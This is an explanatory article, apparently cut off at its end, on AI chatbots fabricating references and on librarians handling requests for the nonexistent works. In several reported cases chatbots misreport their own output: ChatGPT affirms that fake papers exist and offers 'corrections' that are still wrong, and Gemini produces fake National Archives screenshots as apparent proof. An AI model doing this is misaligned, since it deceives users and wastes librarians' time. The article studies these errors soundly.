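# Librarians and fabricated references from AI chatbots

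## What a fabricated reference is and how chatbots produce one

A fabricated reference cites a book, article or archival record that does not exist. Librarians also call it a ghost, phantom or hallucinated reference. Such references became a common problem in libraries after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers in ordinary language and runs on a large language model, which is a statistical model of text. When someone asks a chatbot for reading on a subject, or for an essay with a bibliography, it returns neatly formatted references. Some of these are fabricated, and the person may then ask a library to find the works they cite.

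A reference is the entry, usually at the end of a work, that identifies a source by its authors, year and title and, for an article, its journal, volume and pages. A citation is the place in the text that points to that entry. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, and *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) uses "citation" for the entry. The sociologist Robert Merton held that a reference leads readers to work they may not know and credits whoever did that work. The librarian Blechinger (2026) applies this to chatbots in *Probabilistic Obliteration and Formulaic Fabrication*. A fabricated reference cannot lead readers to a source, but it may still credit a real scholar with something she never wrote.

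Most recent journal articles carry a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent identifier that a publisher or repository registers for a single work. Looking up a valid DOI leads to the work's page. To find a work without a DOI, people search a bibliographic index, a database of records of works. WorldCat records what libraries hold, Crossref stores the records that publishers register along with their DOIs, and OpenAlex and Google Scholar cover scholarly writing more broadly. None of these indexes is complete, so an unmatched reference, one with no corresponding record, may be fabricated or real. The work might exist only in print, or the reference might contain a typing error. The librarian Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, gives the example of an author's initials changing from C.L. to C.H., which can be enough to prevent a match. A false alarm occurs when a checker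 flags a real work as fabricated.

Libraries mostly encounter these references when patrons, the people who use a library or archive, request the items. If the local collection lacks an item, the library usually obtains it from another library through interlibrary loan. Staff use the reference to work out which library holds the item, so they cannot fill a request for a work that does not exist.

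### What counts as fabricated

Besides being fabricated, a reference can be corrupted or unsupported. A corrupted reference names a real work but gets details wrong, such as the year, the journal or the DOI. An unsupported citation points to a real work that does not support the claim it is cited for, which Tay calls citation unfaithfulness. One answer can contain more than one of these faults. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for literature on antipsychotic treatment and the thalamus, a brain region. One of the five references he got was to a well-known study of brain changes that did not focus on the thalamus, so the citation was unsupported. He could trace only one of the other four, and the DOIs led to unrelated papers.

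*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a corrupted reference to the work of the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified him that a dentistry journal had cited him. He recognised that the cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference placed it in *Nature* and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dentistry paper traced the error to a language model's suggestion, and the journal has since corrected the reference to point to the preprint.

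Researchers who count fabricated references need a rule for such cases. Walters and Wilder counted a reference as real if they found a work whose title and authors both matched or nearly matched, and they counted a wrong journal as an error. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, used much the same rule to test GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

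In 2023 McGowan and colleagues asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for research on using language processing to assess suicidal behaviour. According to Linardon and colleagues, all five references it returned had the titles of real papers but the wrong authors. Read strictly, the rule makes these references fabricated because the authors do not match. But Linardon and colleagues explain that the rule is meant to tolerate errors as long as a checker can reliably trace the reference to an actual source. By that reasoning the five are corrupted, which is surely the better reading for a library, since a patron who brings one in can still get the paper. This depends on the title being distinctive, because a title like "Annual report" with the wrong author is not enough to identify a source.

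A reference to a chapter is fabricated if the book exists but has no such chapter, because the chapter is the cited work. In Walters and Wilder's set, GPT-4 put most of its invented chapters into books that do exist.

The fabrication rate, or the share of references in a set that are fabricated, depends on where a researcher draws the line between a fabricated reference and a real one with errors. Linardon and colleagues judged 35 of GPT-4o's 176 references fabricated. Of the 141 they accepted as real, 22 had an error in the title. A checker who required exact titles could have counted 57 as fabricated.

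Tay counts retracted papers and articles from paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of sham research) as real references because they exist, whatever their quality.

People also disagree about the word "hallucination", the usual name for false statements from a chatbot. Emsley calls it a misnomer, because hallucinations are false perceptions and a chatbot that invents an article has not perceived anything. He prefers "fabrication" and "falsification", which he takes from the US government's definition of research misconduct, or "confabulation" if one assumes no malicious intent. Blechinger reports a different complaint, that the word makes the software seem conscious and suggests that it knows the correct answer whenever it is not hallucinating. Critics have proposed "bullshit" and "mirages" instead. The same objection partly applies to "fabrication", since in a misconduct inquiry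 it describes something a person does. When applied to the reference rather than the chatbot, it means only that someone or something made up the entry and that the cited work does not exist.

### An invented article, part by part

Naddaf and Quill examine one reference that an AI model generated during a 2025 study. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351–378, and includes a DOI. The article does not exist, but almost every part of the entry has a real counterpart.

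The three names in the reference belong to real researchers who have worked together on its topic. Jessica Schleider is a psychologist at Northwestern University who studies single-session interventions, which are treatments designed to work in one sitting. *Implicit theories and youth mental health problems* (Schleider, Abel and Weisz, 2015) is a meta-analysis on another subject. Schleider's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) also lists a 2019 paper by the same three people, in the same order, that reports on a single-session intervention for anxiety and depression in young people.

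In 2020 Schleider and three other colleagues published "Future directions in single-session youth mental health interventions", which shares most of its words with the invented title. The journal is also believable, because she did write for the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, though in 2025 and with different co-authors. The title of that article begins with "Single-session interventions for mental health". Her publication list for 2022 has nothing that matches the reference.

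The invented reference gives the right volume number for 2022, and its length of 28 pages is about right, but its page range overlaps two real articles. In the Annual Review of Clinical Psychology's *Volume 18, 2022*, a 29-page article on recurrent depression runs from page 329 to page 357, and the next, a 27-page article on suicide among African American adolescents, runs from page 359 to page 385. The invented article would have to begin inside the first and end inside the second.

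Naddaf and Quill point out that the DOI leads to no publication but begins like the journal's genuine ones. It also shares the later digits 081219 with the DOI of a real article in the same volume, on the training of clinical psychologists. The real DOI ends in 081219-092500 and the invented one in 081219-102012.

Nobody can tell from the entry which of these texts, if any, the model was trained on. But the comparison explains why knowledge of a field offers so little protection. Emsley grew more enthusiastic when he saw his five references, because they named established researchers and reputable journals.

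Most fabricated references mix real and invented elements. Joe Shockman, who runs a company that checks references, calls them "Frankenstein" citations. The librarian Alex Watson examined 46 suspected fabrications that reached him at the University of Mississippi in spring 2023, and by Blechinger's account 44 of them combined at least one real element with invented ones. Walters and Wilder found that only 2% of the fabricated articles in their set named a journal that did not exist. Even a working DOI is weak evidence that a reference is real. In an experiment by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of its fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated topics.

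### Writing a reference from memory

How a chatbot produces a fabricated reference depends on where it gets its material. In the simplest arrangement, it relies on a language model alone and looks nothing up. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates, from all the text so far, how probable each possible next token is, using what it learned in training on an enormous body of text. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it, and repeats the calculation. Blechinger, borrowing a phrase from Stephen Wolfram, describes the result as a "reasonable continuation" of what came before.

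This could explain the Schleider reference. Given the subject and the surname Schleider, the names Abel and Weisz are likely to come next. Given the journal and the year 2022, the volume number 18 is close to certain, because year and volume go together in every correct reference to that journal. But nothing earlier in the entry determines the page numbers, so the model has to choose among many that are about equally probable. The resulting reference has parts that fit together, but it matches no real work. The errors in GPT-3.5's references to real works are consistent with this explanation. Walters and Wilder found a wrong volume, issue or page number in 34% of articles and chapters, and a wrong title in only 6% of works.

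Walters and Wilder doubt that prediction fully explains how ChatGPT produces references. If it did, they argue, one might expect every reference to be fabricated or wrong, and many are correct. They suggest that the software may try to recognise references and copy them exactly, and that it fabricates one when it fails to recognise one. But prediction alone can also produce a correct reference to a famous paper, because that reference appears many times in the training text in nearly the same words. With an obscure paper, the model has much less to go on. Consistent with this, Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated fewer references about major depression than about two disorders with smaller literatures. They did not look inside the model, so this explanation remains an interpretation.

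Walters and Wilder also seem right that replacing a word with a more common synonym is harmless in ordinary prose, and often helpful, but in a title it corrupts the text a librarian would type into a search box. The habit helps chatbots write fluently but makes them bad at citing sources.

This also explains why asking the chatbot whether a reference is real is of little use. Unless it runs a search, it generates the answer the same way it generated the reference. When Emsley told ChatGPT to check one of its wrong references, it replied with an apology and a "correct" version that was also wrong, and the third attempt was no better. One of the 84 papers that Walters and Wilder generated did include an unprompted note that its bibliography entries were samples and did not represent actual sources.

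### Searching the open web

Most current chatbots can search the web. The software turns the user's question into a query, fetches some pages and gives their text to the model, which then writes its answer. Looking up documents and giving them to a model before it answers is called retrieval, and engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation. Tay compares a chatbot without retrieval to a person who cites papers from memory and never checks them.

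Retrieval helps a great deal, since copying a reference from a page is easier than reconstructing it. By the end of 2025, Tay no longer considered fabricated references a serious issue at his own institution. But the model still writes out the author, title and year token by token, and can get them wrong. The web also contains fabricated references, in published articles and in places such as the placeholder records that Google Scholar creates for works it cannot find.

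Tay tested this with a nonexistent paper that people were discussing on the social network Bluesky. He asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-5.2 Instant, to find it. ChatGPT answered that the paper existed and offered as evidence a web page from another journal that had only cited it. The paid version, which spends longer on a question, sometimes found the Bluesky discussion and concluded that the paper was fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. Those models are no longer current, but they were only part of the problem. A search for a title finds pages that mention it, and a person or chatbot that doesn't look for the article itself can easily mistake a mention for evidence that the article exists.

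### Drawing on a closed collection

Research tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind search a fixed body of scholarly records instead of the open web, typically those of the indexes Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A closed collection permits a stricter design, in which the language model never writes a reference at all. Tay sets out one version in four steps:

1. The database gives every passage in the collection a unique identifier, and each passage that a search returns brings its identifier along.
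2. The model writes an answer from those passages. Wherever a reference belongs it writes only the identifier, as its developers have trained and instructed it to do.
3. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks that each identifier in the answer exists in the database and belongs to a passage that the search returned.
4. Ordinary software replaces each identifier with the full reference that the database has stored.

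His example is a question about the oldest public branch library in Singapore. The search returns several passages, one of which places the first such library in Queenstown. The model writes that the oldest branch library is in Queenstown and adds that passage's code, and the software replaces the code with the reference.

This comes close to ruling out fabricated references. A model that never writes a name, title or year cannot get one wrong, and if it writes an identifier that does not exist, the third step catches it. Tay cites a 2023 thesis which found that even early tools of this general type, including Elicit and Scopus AI, did not fabricate references. Most of the remaining errors come from the stored records, such as a wrong year where an index has merged a preprint with the published version. The collection may also contain a chatbot-written paper with a made-up bibliography, but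 a reference to that paper would still be to a real paper.

The four steps don't catch unsupported citations, because they all deal with the identifier and none compares the sentence with the passage. Suppose the model wrote that the oldest branch library was in some other district, and attached the code of the Queenstown passage. It would pass the check because the code is valid and the search did return it, and the reader would see a false statement with a valid reference. Developers can also test whether the passage implies the sentence, but Tay considers none of the existing methods foolproof. Blechinger points out a related weakness, which is that the system sometimes gives an answer when no passage in the collection contains one, although it should decline.

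Web search cannot work the same way, because the method needs a list of works that someone has already confirmed are real, and the open web has no such list. A chatbot can attach a code to each web page it fetches, but the code verifies only the page itself. If the page is a journal article whose bibliography includes an invented paper, the software has no stored record to check that paper against.

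### Bad references before chatbots

People have always made mistakes in references. Ojala (2026) once had a part-time job checking bibliographies, some of them by full professors. She reports in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* that scholars do not reliably copy the details of what they cite. One of her examples is O. Uplavici, a nonexistent author. In 1887 the Czech pathologist Jaroslav Hlava published an article on dysentery titled "O úplavici", Czech for "About dysentery". His name was in small type, and someone who did not know Czech mistook the title for the author's name. Dr Uplavici kept appearing in the literature until 1938.

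By the definitions above, this was a corrupted reference, because the article existed but its listed author did not. It lasted half a century because people copied the entry without checking the source. In 2002, Simkin and Roychowdhury, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a way to estimate how common such copying is. Their paper, *Read before you cite!*, looked at misprints. Someone working from the original may well mistype a page number, but is unlikely to make the same mistake as a stranger, so identical misprints suggest copying.

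They took a celebrated physics paper of 1973 with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most popular one occurred 78 times. Suppose that everyone who introduced a new misprint had consulted the original and everyone who repeated an old one had not. The share of readers among citers, *R*, is then roughly the number of distinct misprints *D* divided by the total number *T*:

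*R* ≈ *D*/*T* = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

That is an upper bound, because people who copy can add misprints of their own. To allow for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled each new citer as someone who finds the reference in an earlier paper, then either consults the original (with probability *R*) or copies the entry, and in both cases may slip. With *N* for the total number of citations, the estimate becomes

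*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) ≈ 0.22

A further correction, for the time misprints take to build up, lowers the estimate to 0.17. They therefore report that only about 20% of citers read the original.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's numbers are better evidence of how many people copy references than of how many fail to read the papers. Their count of readers includes anyone who checked the entry against a trusted source, such as a well-kept database. On the other hand, a person can read a paper and still copy the reference from somebody else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury acknowledged the public debate on this point in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a follow-up on twelve papers. Their estimate also rests on the roughly 5% of citers whose entries contained a misprint, and assumes that the rest behaved alike. They put the chance of making the same misprint by accident at one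 in 10,000, which is too low because there are only 36 ways to get a single digit of a four-digit number wrong. Even so, coincidence is very unlikely to have produced the same misprint 78 times.

All of these errors began with a real work. There is less evidence than one might expect that people also invented whole works by accident before chatbots existed. Tay believes they did, by merging two similar papers into one or by misremembering, which is plausible. His main evidence is the nonexistent paper from Bluesky. Google Scholar listed 43 citations to it, some from articles dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, although he warned that those dates might be unreliable. A reader then checked the citing works and reported under his post that all 41 they could follow up dated from 31 December 2023 or later, and that the supposed 2021 article had a submission date in 2025.

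The reader also noticed that the references differed. The works contained at least 30 different ones, including nine to nonexistent books from one publisher, with varying subtitles and years, and four to encyclopedia entries with different invented DOIs. Only three of the references were identical. In the physics case, only 45 of the 196 misprints were distinct, because people were copying one another. Here hardly anyone had copied, as one would expect if chatbots had made up most of the references separately each time.

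## Requests for nonexistent sources at libraries and archives

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, students began asking librarians for works it had invented. Leo Lo, now the University Librarian at the University of Virginia, was working at another institution in December 2022 when requests for nonexistent books and articles started to arrive. According to UVA Today's *Q&A* with him, the authors and titles seemed plausible, and the requests alarmed him. Librarians and archivists in North America and Europe have since described many more such requests, though very few have published a number. Most of those who comment on the trend say the requests are increasing.

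### University and specialist libraries

AskAway, an online chat service staffed by librarians in British Columbia, encountered requests for nonexistent sources early. Its *How to Handle AI Generated References*, written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, describes a patron who wanted the full text of "The African American Dream: A Conceptual Framework". The reference gave a page range in a 2009 issue of the *Journal of African American Studies*. The journal exists, the volume and issue numbers were valid and the author was a real scholar, but he had published no such paper there. Some patrons told AskAway's staff that a chatbot had supplied their references. When patrons didn't mention this, a librarian could search for a long time before suspecting that a reference was fabricated.

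Alex Watson examined 46 suspected fabricated references at the University of Mississippi in spring 2023. His report is one of the few that give a number, but working out how common such requests were would also require a count of the ordinary requests that arrived in the same months.

Downes (2026), in *AI hallucinations*, a guide for users of a British health library, examines a reference to an article that someone had requested from a National Health Service trust in London. The article was not in the issue named. The contents page listed only one of the two supposed authors, for a different article, and the reference gave that person the other author's initials. The page range overlapped two real articles, as in the invented Schleider reference. Downes attributes the entry to an AI that watched someone browse related articles and guessed what they might want next. The reference alone cannot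 establish this, and a language model can produce such an entry without watching anybody. Librarians can often tell that a reference is wrong, but they usually have to infer where it came from, or ask. One librarian, whom Futurism quotes from Bluesky, had reached the third citation on a student's list without finding any of them before asking where the list came from. The student admitted that it came from Google's AI summary.

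Law libraries receive a slightly different kind of request, in which people ask whether a citation is real. The library team at The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, reports more of these enquiries, about cases, acts and commentaries. When one enquirer wanted the explanatory memorandum to an act, the team searched parliamentary and legal databases, free websites, Google Books and printed volumes. As Counsel's *Hallucinated case citations* points out, law librarians have always dealt with garbled case citations, but invented ones were rarer until fairly recently. These enquiries are partly good news, because a lawyer who asks whether a case exists has not yet cited it in court. Since people are asking about citations they are unsure of, some will turn out to be genuine.

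Emilia Marcyk, who runs reference and discovery services at Michigan State University's library, told the local public radio station WKAR in January 2026 that before ChatGPT she could be "relatively certain" that a citation someone sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get. She can no longer assume that, and she finds invented references harder to spot than they used to be. She has also noticed that some patrons now arrive with an answer already in mind and want help verifying it. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* reports that librarians in general are getting more requests for references that don't exist, but it quotes only Marcyk and gives no count. SDSU Library's *What is an AI hallucination?* says staff at San Diego State University "often" see such requests, but it gives no figures either.

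Ojala, who edits the magazine *Online Searcher*, had expected fewer of these requests as the problem became widely known. In March 2026 she wrote that she had been wrong: "The requests keep coming." WKAR reported an increase, while Ojala said only that the requests had continued. Her account still suggests that the problem outlasted the first months of ChatGPT, when few users knew that it could invent a source.

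Awareness of chatbots may also do little good if a patron got the reference from somewhere other than a chatbot. Retraction Watch reported that a hospital librarian named Waite found that 12 of the 14 references in an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* did not exist. A reader of the article who asked a library for one of those 12 would be making a sensible request. Library software can make this mistake easier. Tay describes publishers' platforms that link each entry in a bibliography to the reader's library. Even if the entry is fabricated, the link opens what looks like a normal catalogue record, from which the reader can order the item through interlibrary loan.

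### Public libraries and a newspaper reading list

The best-known requests at public libraries also came from people who had not necessarily used a chatbot. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* on 15 May 2025 and the *Chicago Sun-Times* on 18 May carried a supplement called "Heat Index", which listed 15 books to read over the summer (Hershberger 2025, *Newspapers Run Fake Summer Reading List*). Only five of the books were real, including Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine* and Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse* (KPBS 2025). The invented ones included *Tidewater*, credited to Isabel Allende, and *The Rainmakers*, a novel about artificial rain in the American West credited to Percival Everett, who had just won the Pulitzer Prize for fiction.

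Both newspapers got the list from King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. It carried no byline. Its author, Marco Buscaglia, admitted that he had used AI for research and had not checked the results. King Features fired him, Bauder (2025) reported in *Fictional Fiction* for the Associated Press.

The usual summary is that ten of the 15 books did not exist, which is true if a book means a title together with its author. Futurism checked the first ten entries and found that some of the titles belonged to real books by other people. Under Walters and Wilder's rule for references, these entries are still fabricated because the author is wrong. That rule seems right here too, since a patron who asks for the new Allende novel does not want someone else's book with the same title.

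Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told Claire Woodcock of 404 Media in September 2025 that patrons had been asking him for nonexistent books since late 2022, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The requests escalated in the summer of 2025, when people came in asking for the invented titles from the newspapers. He was also getting requests for other nonexistent media, and more requests for nonexistent things overall than ever before, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*. He now looks for a requested title in his library's catalogue, then in WorldCat, and becomes suspicious if neither has it.

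Kristan's summer is unusual because the cause of at least some of the requests is known. Newspapers printed specific titles on known days, and patrons then asked for those titles. For the same reason, that summer is a poor guide to how often people ask public libraries for books that a chatbot invented in their own conversations. Two widely read newspapers can produce many requests for the same ten titles, and the number will fall once people forget the list. A library could count those requests exactly, because it knows which titles to search for in its records, but none appears to have published a count.

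His account also became broader as others repeated it. Slashdot's *Librarians Are Being Asked To Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, a summary of the 404 Media article for a technology forum, begins with "Libraries nationwide" receiving these requests, although only one librarian had described them. Libraries across the country may well have received them, since both newspapers have a large readership and the story was national news.

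Surveys of library staff have not yet shown how often patrons ask for sources that do not exist. Woodcock's article mentions early results from the Library Freedom Project, which trains librarians in privacy, but these concern how far patrons trust chatbots and how they treat staff, and include no figures. In August 2025 the Library of Virginia surveyed the state's public library directors and staff, and 331 staff responded. The published results describe how staff use AI and how they feel about it (28% were anxious, 11% excited), but not how often they receive such requests.

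### Archives and unique records

Archives hold mostly unpublished material, such as letters, case files and minutes, and usually have the only copy. Patrons identify an item by the archive's own reference number rather than by author and title. A chatbot can invent these numbers as easily as it invents DOIs, and there is no equivalent of WorldCat for looking them up.

The best-known warning comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives in Geneva document more than a century of war and relief work. The ICRC's *Important notice* is undated, but *Scientific American* reported it as new on 8 December 2025. ICRC archivists warn that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other chatbots may make up catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole platforms. The magazine's examples of nonexistent sources include a *Journal of International Relief* and an "International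 Humanitarian Digital Repository".

The ICRC suggests that researchers instead use its official online catalogue, where they can browse the inventories and contact an archivist. They can also consult published scholarship in its library that cites the ICRC's files accurately, and use it as a way into the collection. If they still cannot find a reference, the ICRC asks them not to conclude that it is hiding something. The citation may be incomplete, the document may be in another institution, or an AI may have made the reference up. The ICRC suggests looking into the reference's "administrative history" to find out whether it corresponds to a real source. That is difficult for someone who has only a number from a chatbot, and most people will find the catalogue and an email to the archivists more useful.

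The ICRC's explanation of the risk goes further than the evidence supports. It states that chatbots do no research and always produce an answer, because they cannot indicate that no information exists. This fairly describes a language model that writes from memory and tends strongly to give users what they ask for. But many chatbots search the web, and in Tay's test the paid version of ChatGPT sometimes concluded that a paper was fake. The warning remains sound for archives in particular. Much of their material has only a brief description online, or none, so even a chatbot that searches and reports its results accurately will often find no evidence of whether a document exists.

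Lyn James, a family historian, asked Google's Gemini to help her trace wills from the Prerogative Court of Canterbury, which are now in the UK's National Archives. She told Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine, in *My 'methodology' was a series of errors*, that Gemini produced a 17th-century will that does not exist, along with fake screenshots of the National Archives' website. Such a screenshot is more dangerous than a bare reference number because it looks like proof that somebody has already checked the catalogue. On *Make a records enquiry*, the page people see before they write in, National Archives staff now ask them to verify any document references from an AI first.

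Archivists at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware have noticed a "sharp increase" in the use of chatbots to write reference questions and request material. In *AI for Archival Research?*, McQuirter (2026), the library's reference archivist, sees some benefit in this. When he used chatbots himself, they pointed to Hagley's collections, and such referrals can bring in researchers who had not come across the library in earlier searches. But some of the items chatbots list do not exist, and others are new acquisitions that the staff have not yet processed.

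Those unprocessed acquisitions are real, so a reference to one is not fabricated, even though the request fails just as it would for an invented item. An archive that counted every failed request as a chatbot's invention would therefore exaggerate the problem. McQuirter gives no figures for either kind of request, and the "sharp increase" he describes is in the use of chatbots, not in the number of invented items.

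### The Library of Virginia's estimate

The only widely circulated percentage comes from the Library of Virginia, which is both the state library and the state archive. Vergano interviewed Sarah Falls, the library's chief of researcher engagement, for *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, the *Scientific American* article on the ICRC's warning. He reports that the library estimates 15% of its emailed reference questions are "ChatGPT-generated", and that some of these contain fabricated references to published works and unique historical documents. Library staff had encountered the problem early, and the library's *The Case of the Phantom Article* described it to the public in July 2023, more than two years before the *Scientific American* article.

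The 15% figure covers only emailed questions. It leaves out people who telephone or walk in, who may well use chatbots less, or at least not to write out their question. It also counts any question written by a chatbot, whether or not the sources in it exist. If someone asked ChatGPT to turn rough notes into an email about a real set of county records, that email would be included. A patron who typed her own message and pasted in one invented reference would presumably be left out.

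The share of emailed questions that contain a fabricated reference is therefore unknown. If *q* is the proportion of the chatbot-written emails that contain at least one, these emails make up

0.15 × *q*

of all emailed questions. If a third of them do, the share is 5%. If a tenth do, it is 1.5%. It cannot exceed 15% from this source, and "some" is the only clue to *q* that Vergano gives. Emails that people wrote themselves could add to the total.

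The 15% is also only an estimate, and Vergano does not explain how staff in Virginia arrived at it. Staff have no certain way to recognise a chatbot's prose. When someone asked The National Archives in Britain how many of the freedom of information requests it receives each year were or might be AI-generated, it replied that it had no way of knowing. Staff in Virginia may be in a better position, since a reference librarian often exchanges several messages with a patron and can ask whether they used a chatbot. Falls said that the library would start asking researchers to disclose whether a source came from an AI, which would also make its count more reliable.

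Several outlets repeated the figure within days, but each altered the original claim. Paul's *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI*, in *Popular Science*, gave it as 15% of "all the reference questions" rather than of emailed ones. Futurism kept the restriction to email but omitted "some", so its sentence seems to mean that all of the chatbot-written questions contain fabricated references. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* changed "some" to "often". It also credited Falls with saying that people do not believe librarians who tell them a record does not exist. Other librarians have reported that, but Falls does not say it in Vergano's article.

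"Often" may be closer to the truth. In a Library of Virginia post from mid-2026, Barry Trott, a consultant on the library's staff, wrote that librarians were receiving a growing number of emailed questions that "appear" to come from AI chat tools, and that these often cite nonexistent materials the AI has attributed to the library's own collection. He did not repeat the 15% figure or give a new one. Without a count, nobody outside the library can tell whether the proportion had risen since December or the two accounts describe the same impression in different words.

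The headline of Vergano's article is ambiguous as well. "Record requests" could mean requests for records or an unprecedented number of requests, and a hurried reader will probably take it the second way. The article gives no figures from earlier years for comparison. Anyone who saw the 15% in four publications might also think that four libraries had reported it, when Falls is the original source for all of them.

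### How well the rise is documented

People clearly do ask libraries for works that do not exist. Staff in universities, hospitals, public libraries and archives have independently described such requests, and several have given the full reference so that others can check it. The evidence that these requests are becoming more common is much weaker. It consists almost entirely of librarians' recollections in news stories and blog posts, and librarians who have never had such a request are unlikely to write about it or be interviewed for a story about invented books.

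The reports also cover different things. Kristan describes requests for books that do not exist. Hagley's archivists have seen more questions that chatbots helped to write, and the Law Society has seen more people who want a citation checked. All three could rise because more people use chatbots, even if the number of invented items stayed the same. It would be a mistake to add them up or to treat one as confirmation of another.

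The rise that librarians perceive also partly reflects their own better judgement. In 2022, a librarian who failed to find an article would have blamed a typing error or an obscure journal. Today she suspects a chatbot, so she will recognise fabricated references that she would once have filed as unfindable. However, Marcyk remarks that fabricated references are getting harder to spot, so staff may now be missing some. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

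In the main contrary report, Tay says that fabricated references no longer seem to be a serious issue at his institution, which he attributes to web search. A quick look at librarians' blogs and social media persuaded him that they were still a huge issue elsewhere. His evidence is no better than that of the librarians who disagree with him, since it is also one person's impression of one place. Tay acknowledges this and adds that nobody has good data on how much AI has increased the rate at which people and machines create such references.

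Both sides could be right, because the number of requests for fabricated references depends on how many patrons get references from chatbots, how many references each patron collects, what share are fabricated, and how many of the fabricated ones patrons then request from a library. If three times as many patrons got references from chatbots and the fabrication rate fell by half, libraries would still receive 50% more of these requests, other things being equal. Meanwhile, a university whose students use good research tools could receive hardly any. Archives may be the last to benefit from better chatbots, because so little of their material is on the web for a chatbot to find. That would fit the 2026 reports from Virginia and Hagley, although two institutions are not enough to establish a pattern.

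Dana Laird and Alicia Marrese of the State University of New York at Brockport and Jamia Williams of the University of Utah sought better evidence of how common requests for nonexistent articles are. *Call for Participation* (Laird, Marrese and Williams, 2025) invited academic library workers to fill in one questionnaire if they processed interlibrary loan requests for articles, another if they helped patrons find research materials, or both if they did both jobs. Each took 10 to 15 minutes, and both closed on 17 September 2025. As of early December 2026, no results appear to have been published.

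Once published, the survey results from Laird and colleagues will probably be the best evidence yet of how common it is for academic library staff to receive requests for nonexistent sources. However, the survey relied on volunteers, and staff who had recently spent time searching for an invented article had more reason to take part. The results also may not settle whether these requests are increasing, because a single round of questions cannot measure change unless respondents accurately remember how things were a year or two earlier.

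To measure how often people request nonexistent sources, a library would have to log its requests, and none appears to have published such a log. Interlibrary loan is the obvious place to start, because staff handle each request separately and must give a reason when they cannot fill it. A library could sample the same number of requests from each year since 2021, check every unfilled one by the same method, and report the share of all sampled requests that were for nonexistent works. The years before ChatGPT would show how common such requests already were, which nobody knows at present.

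## How a librarian establishes that a source does not exist

A librarian can show that a source exists by producing it, but to show that it does not exist, she would have to look everywhere it might be, which nobody can do. Glynn (2025), writing from a health sciences library in Louisville, Kentucky, reports in *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations* that confirming a real reference is usually trivial, while disproving an invented one takes a long time and may be impossible.

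Courts can get around this problem by requiring whoever cites a source to produce it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When neither the opposing side nor the court could find the decisions, the court ordered the lawyers to submit the full text. They could produce only excerpts, which ChatGPT had also made up. Glynn wants journals to require authors to submit a copy of everything they cite. A library cannot require this, because patrons request articles they do not have. But a librarian can ask a patron where she saw the reference, and in one early case the answer was more useful than any index.

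### A phantom article in Virginia

In June 2023 a researcher asked the Library of Virginia for an academic journal article from the 1970s. Dave Grabarek, a member of the library's staff, searched the print and digital versions of the journal and online indexes but didn't find it. He then asked Rebecca Schneider, the reference librarian on duty, who later described the case on the library's blog. She repeated his search and tried JSTOR, a large database of academic journals, and WorldCat. Schneider then went through the endnotes of the author's other books, while Grabarek searched printed bibliographic indexes that Schneider had not used since library school.

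They persisted because a failed search usually means somebody has made a mistake. Schneider once had a request for "Chicago in Black and White" and realised the patron wanted Erik Larson's *The Devil in the White City*. But this reference did not look garbled, because the journal, issue and date matched a real publication and the author was a noted scholar of American legal history.

The librarians had found only one place that cited the article, a history piece on a news aggregator website. Schneider had at first dismissed the piece as clickbait. When she read its 300 words carefully, she noticed repetitive language and a last paragraph that seemed disconnected from the rest, which reminded her of samples of ChatGPT's writing. Two of its three scholarly sources did not exist, including the article the researcher wanted. Whoever posted the piece had not mentioned using AI.

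Schneider then asked ChatGPT for an article, with scholarly citations, about the singer Ella Fitzgerald. Of the four sources it listed, one had the wrong publisher, one was a children's book listed under the wrong author, and two did not exist. This shows that ChatGPT could have written the web post's bibliography. She believes it did because of the post's style, but she reports no confirmation from the person who uploaded the post.

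Her conclusion about the article is better supported. Grabarek's first search showed that the reference was wrong, because the article was not in the journal issue cited. The article might still have existed, perhaps in another journal or year, and the librarians spent the rest of their time on that possibility. The web post made it much less likely, because the only known citation came from a text that also cited an invented source. Schneider wrote that she should have read the post carefully at the start.

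### A search sequence

The most efficient next step in a search for a lost object is the one with the best chance of success for the time it takes. For a reference, that suggests searching in roughly the following order.

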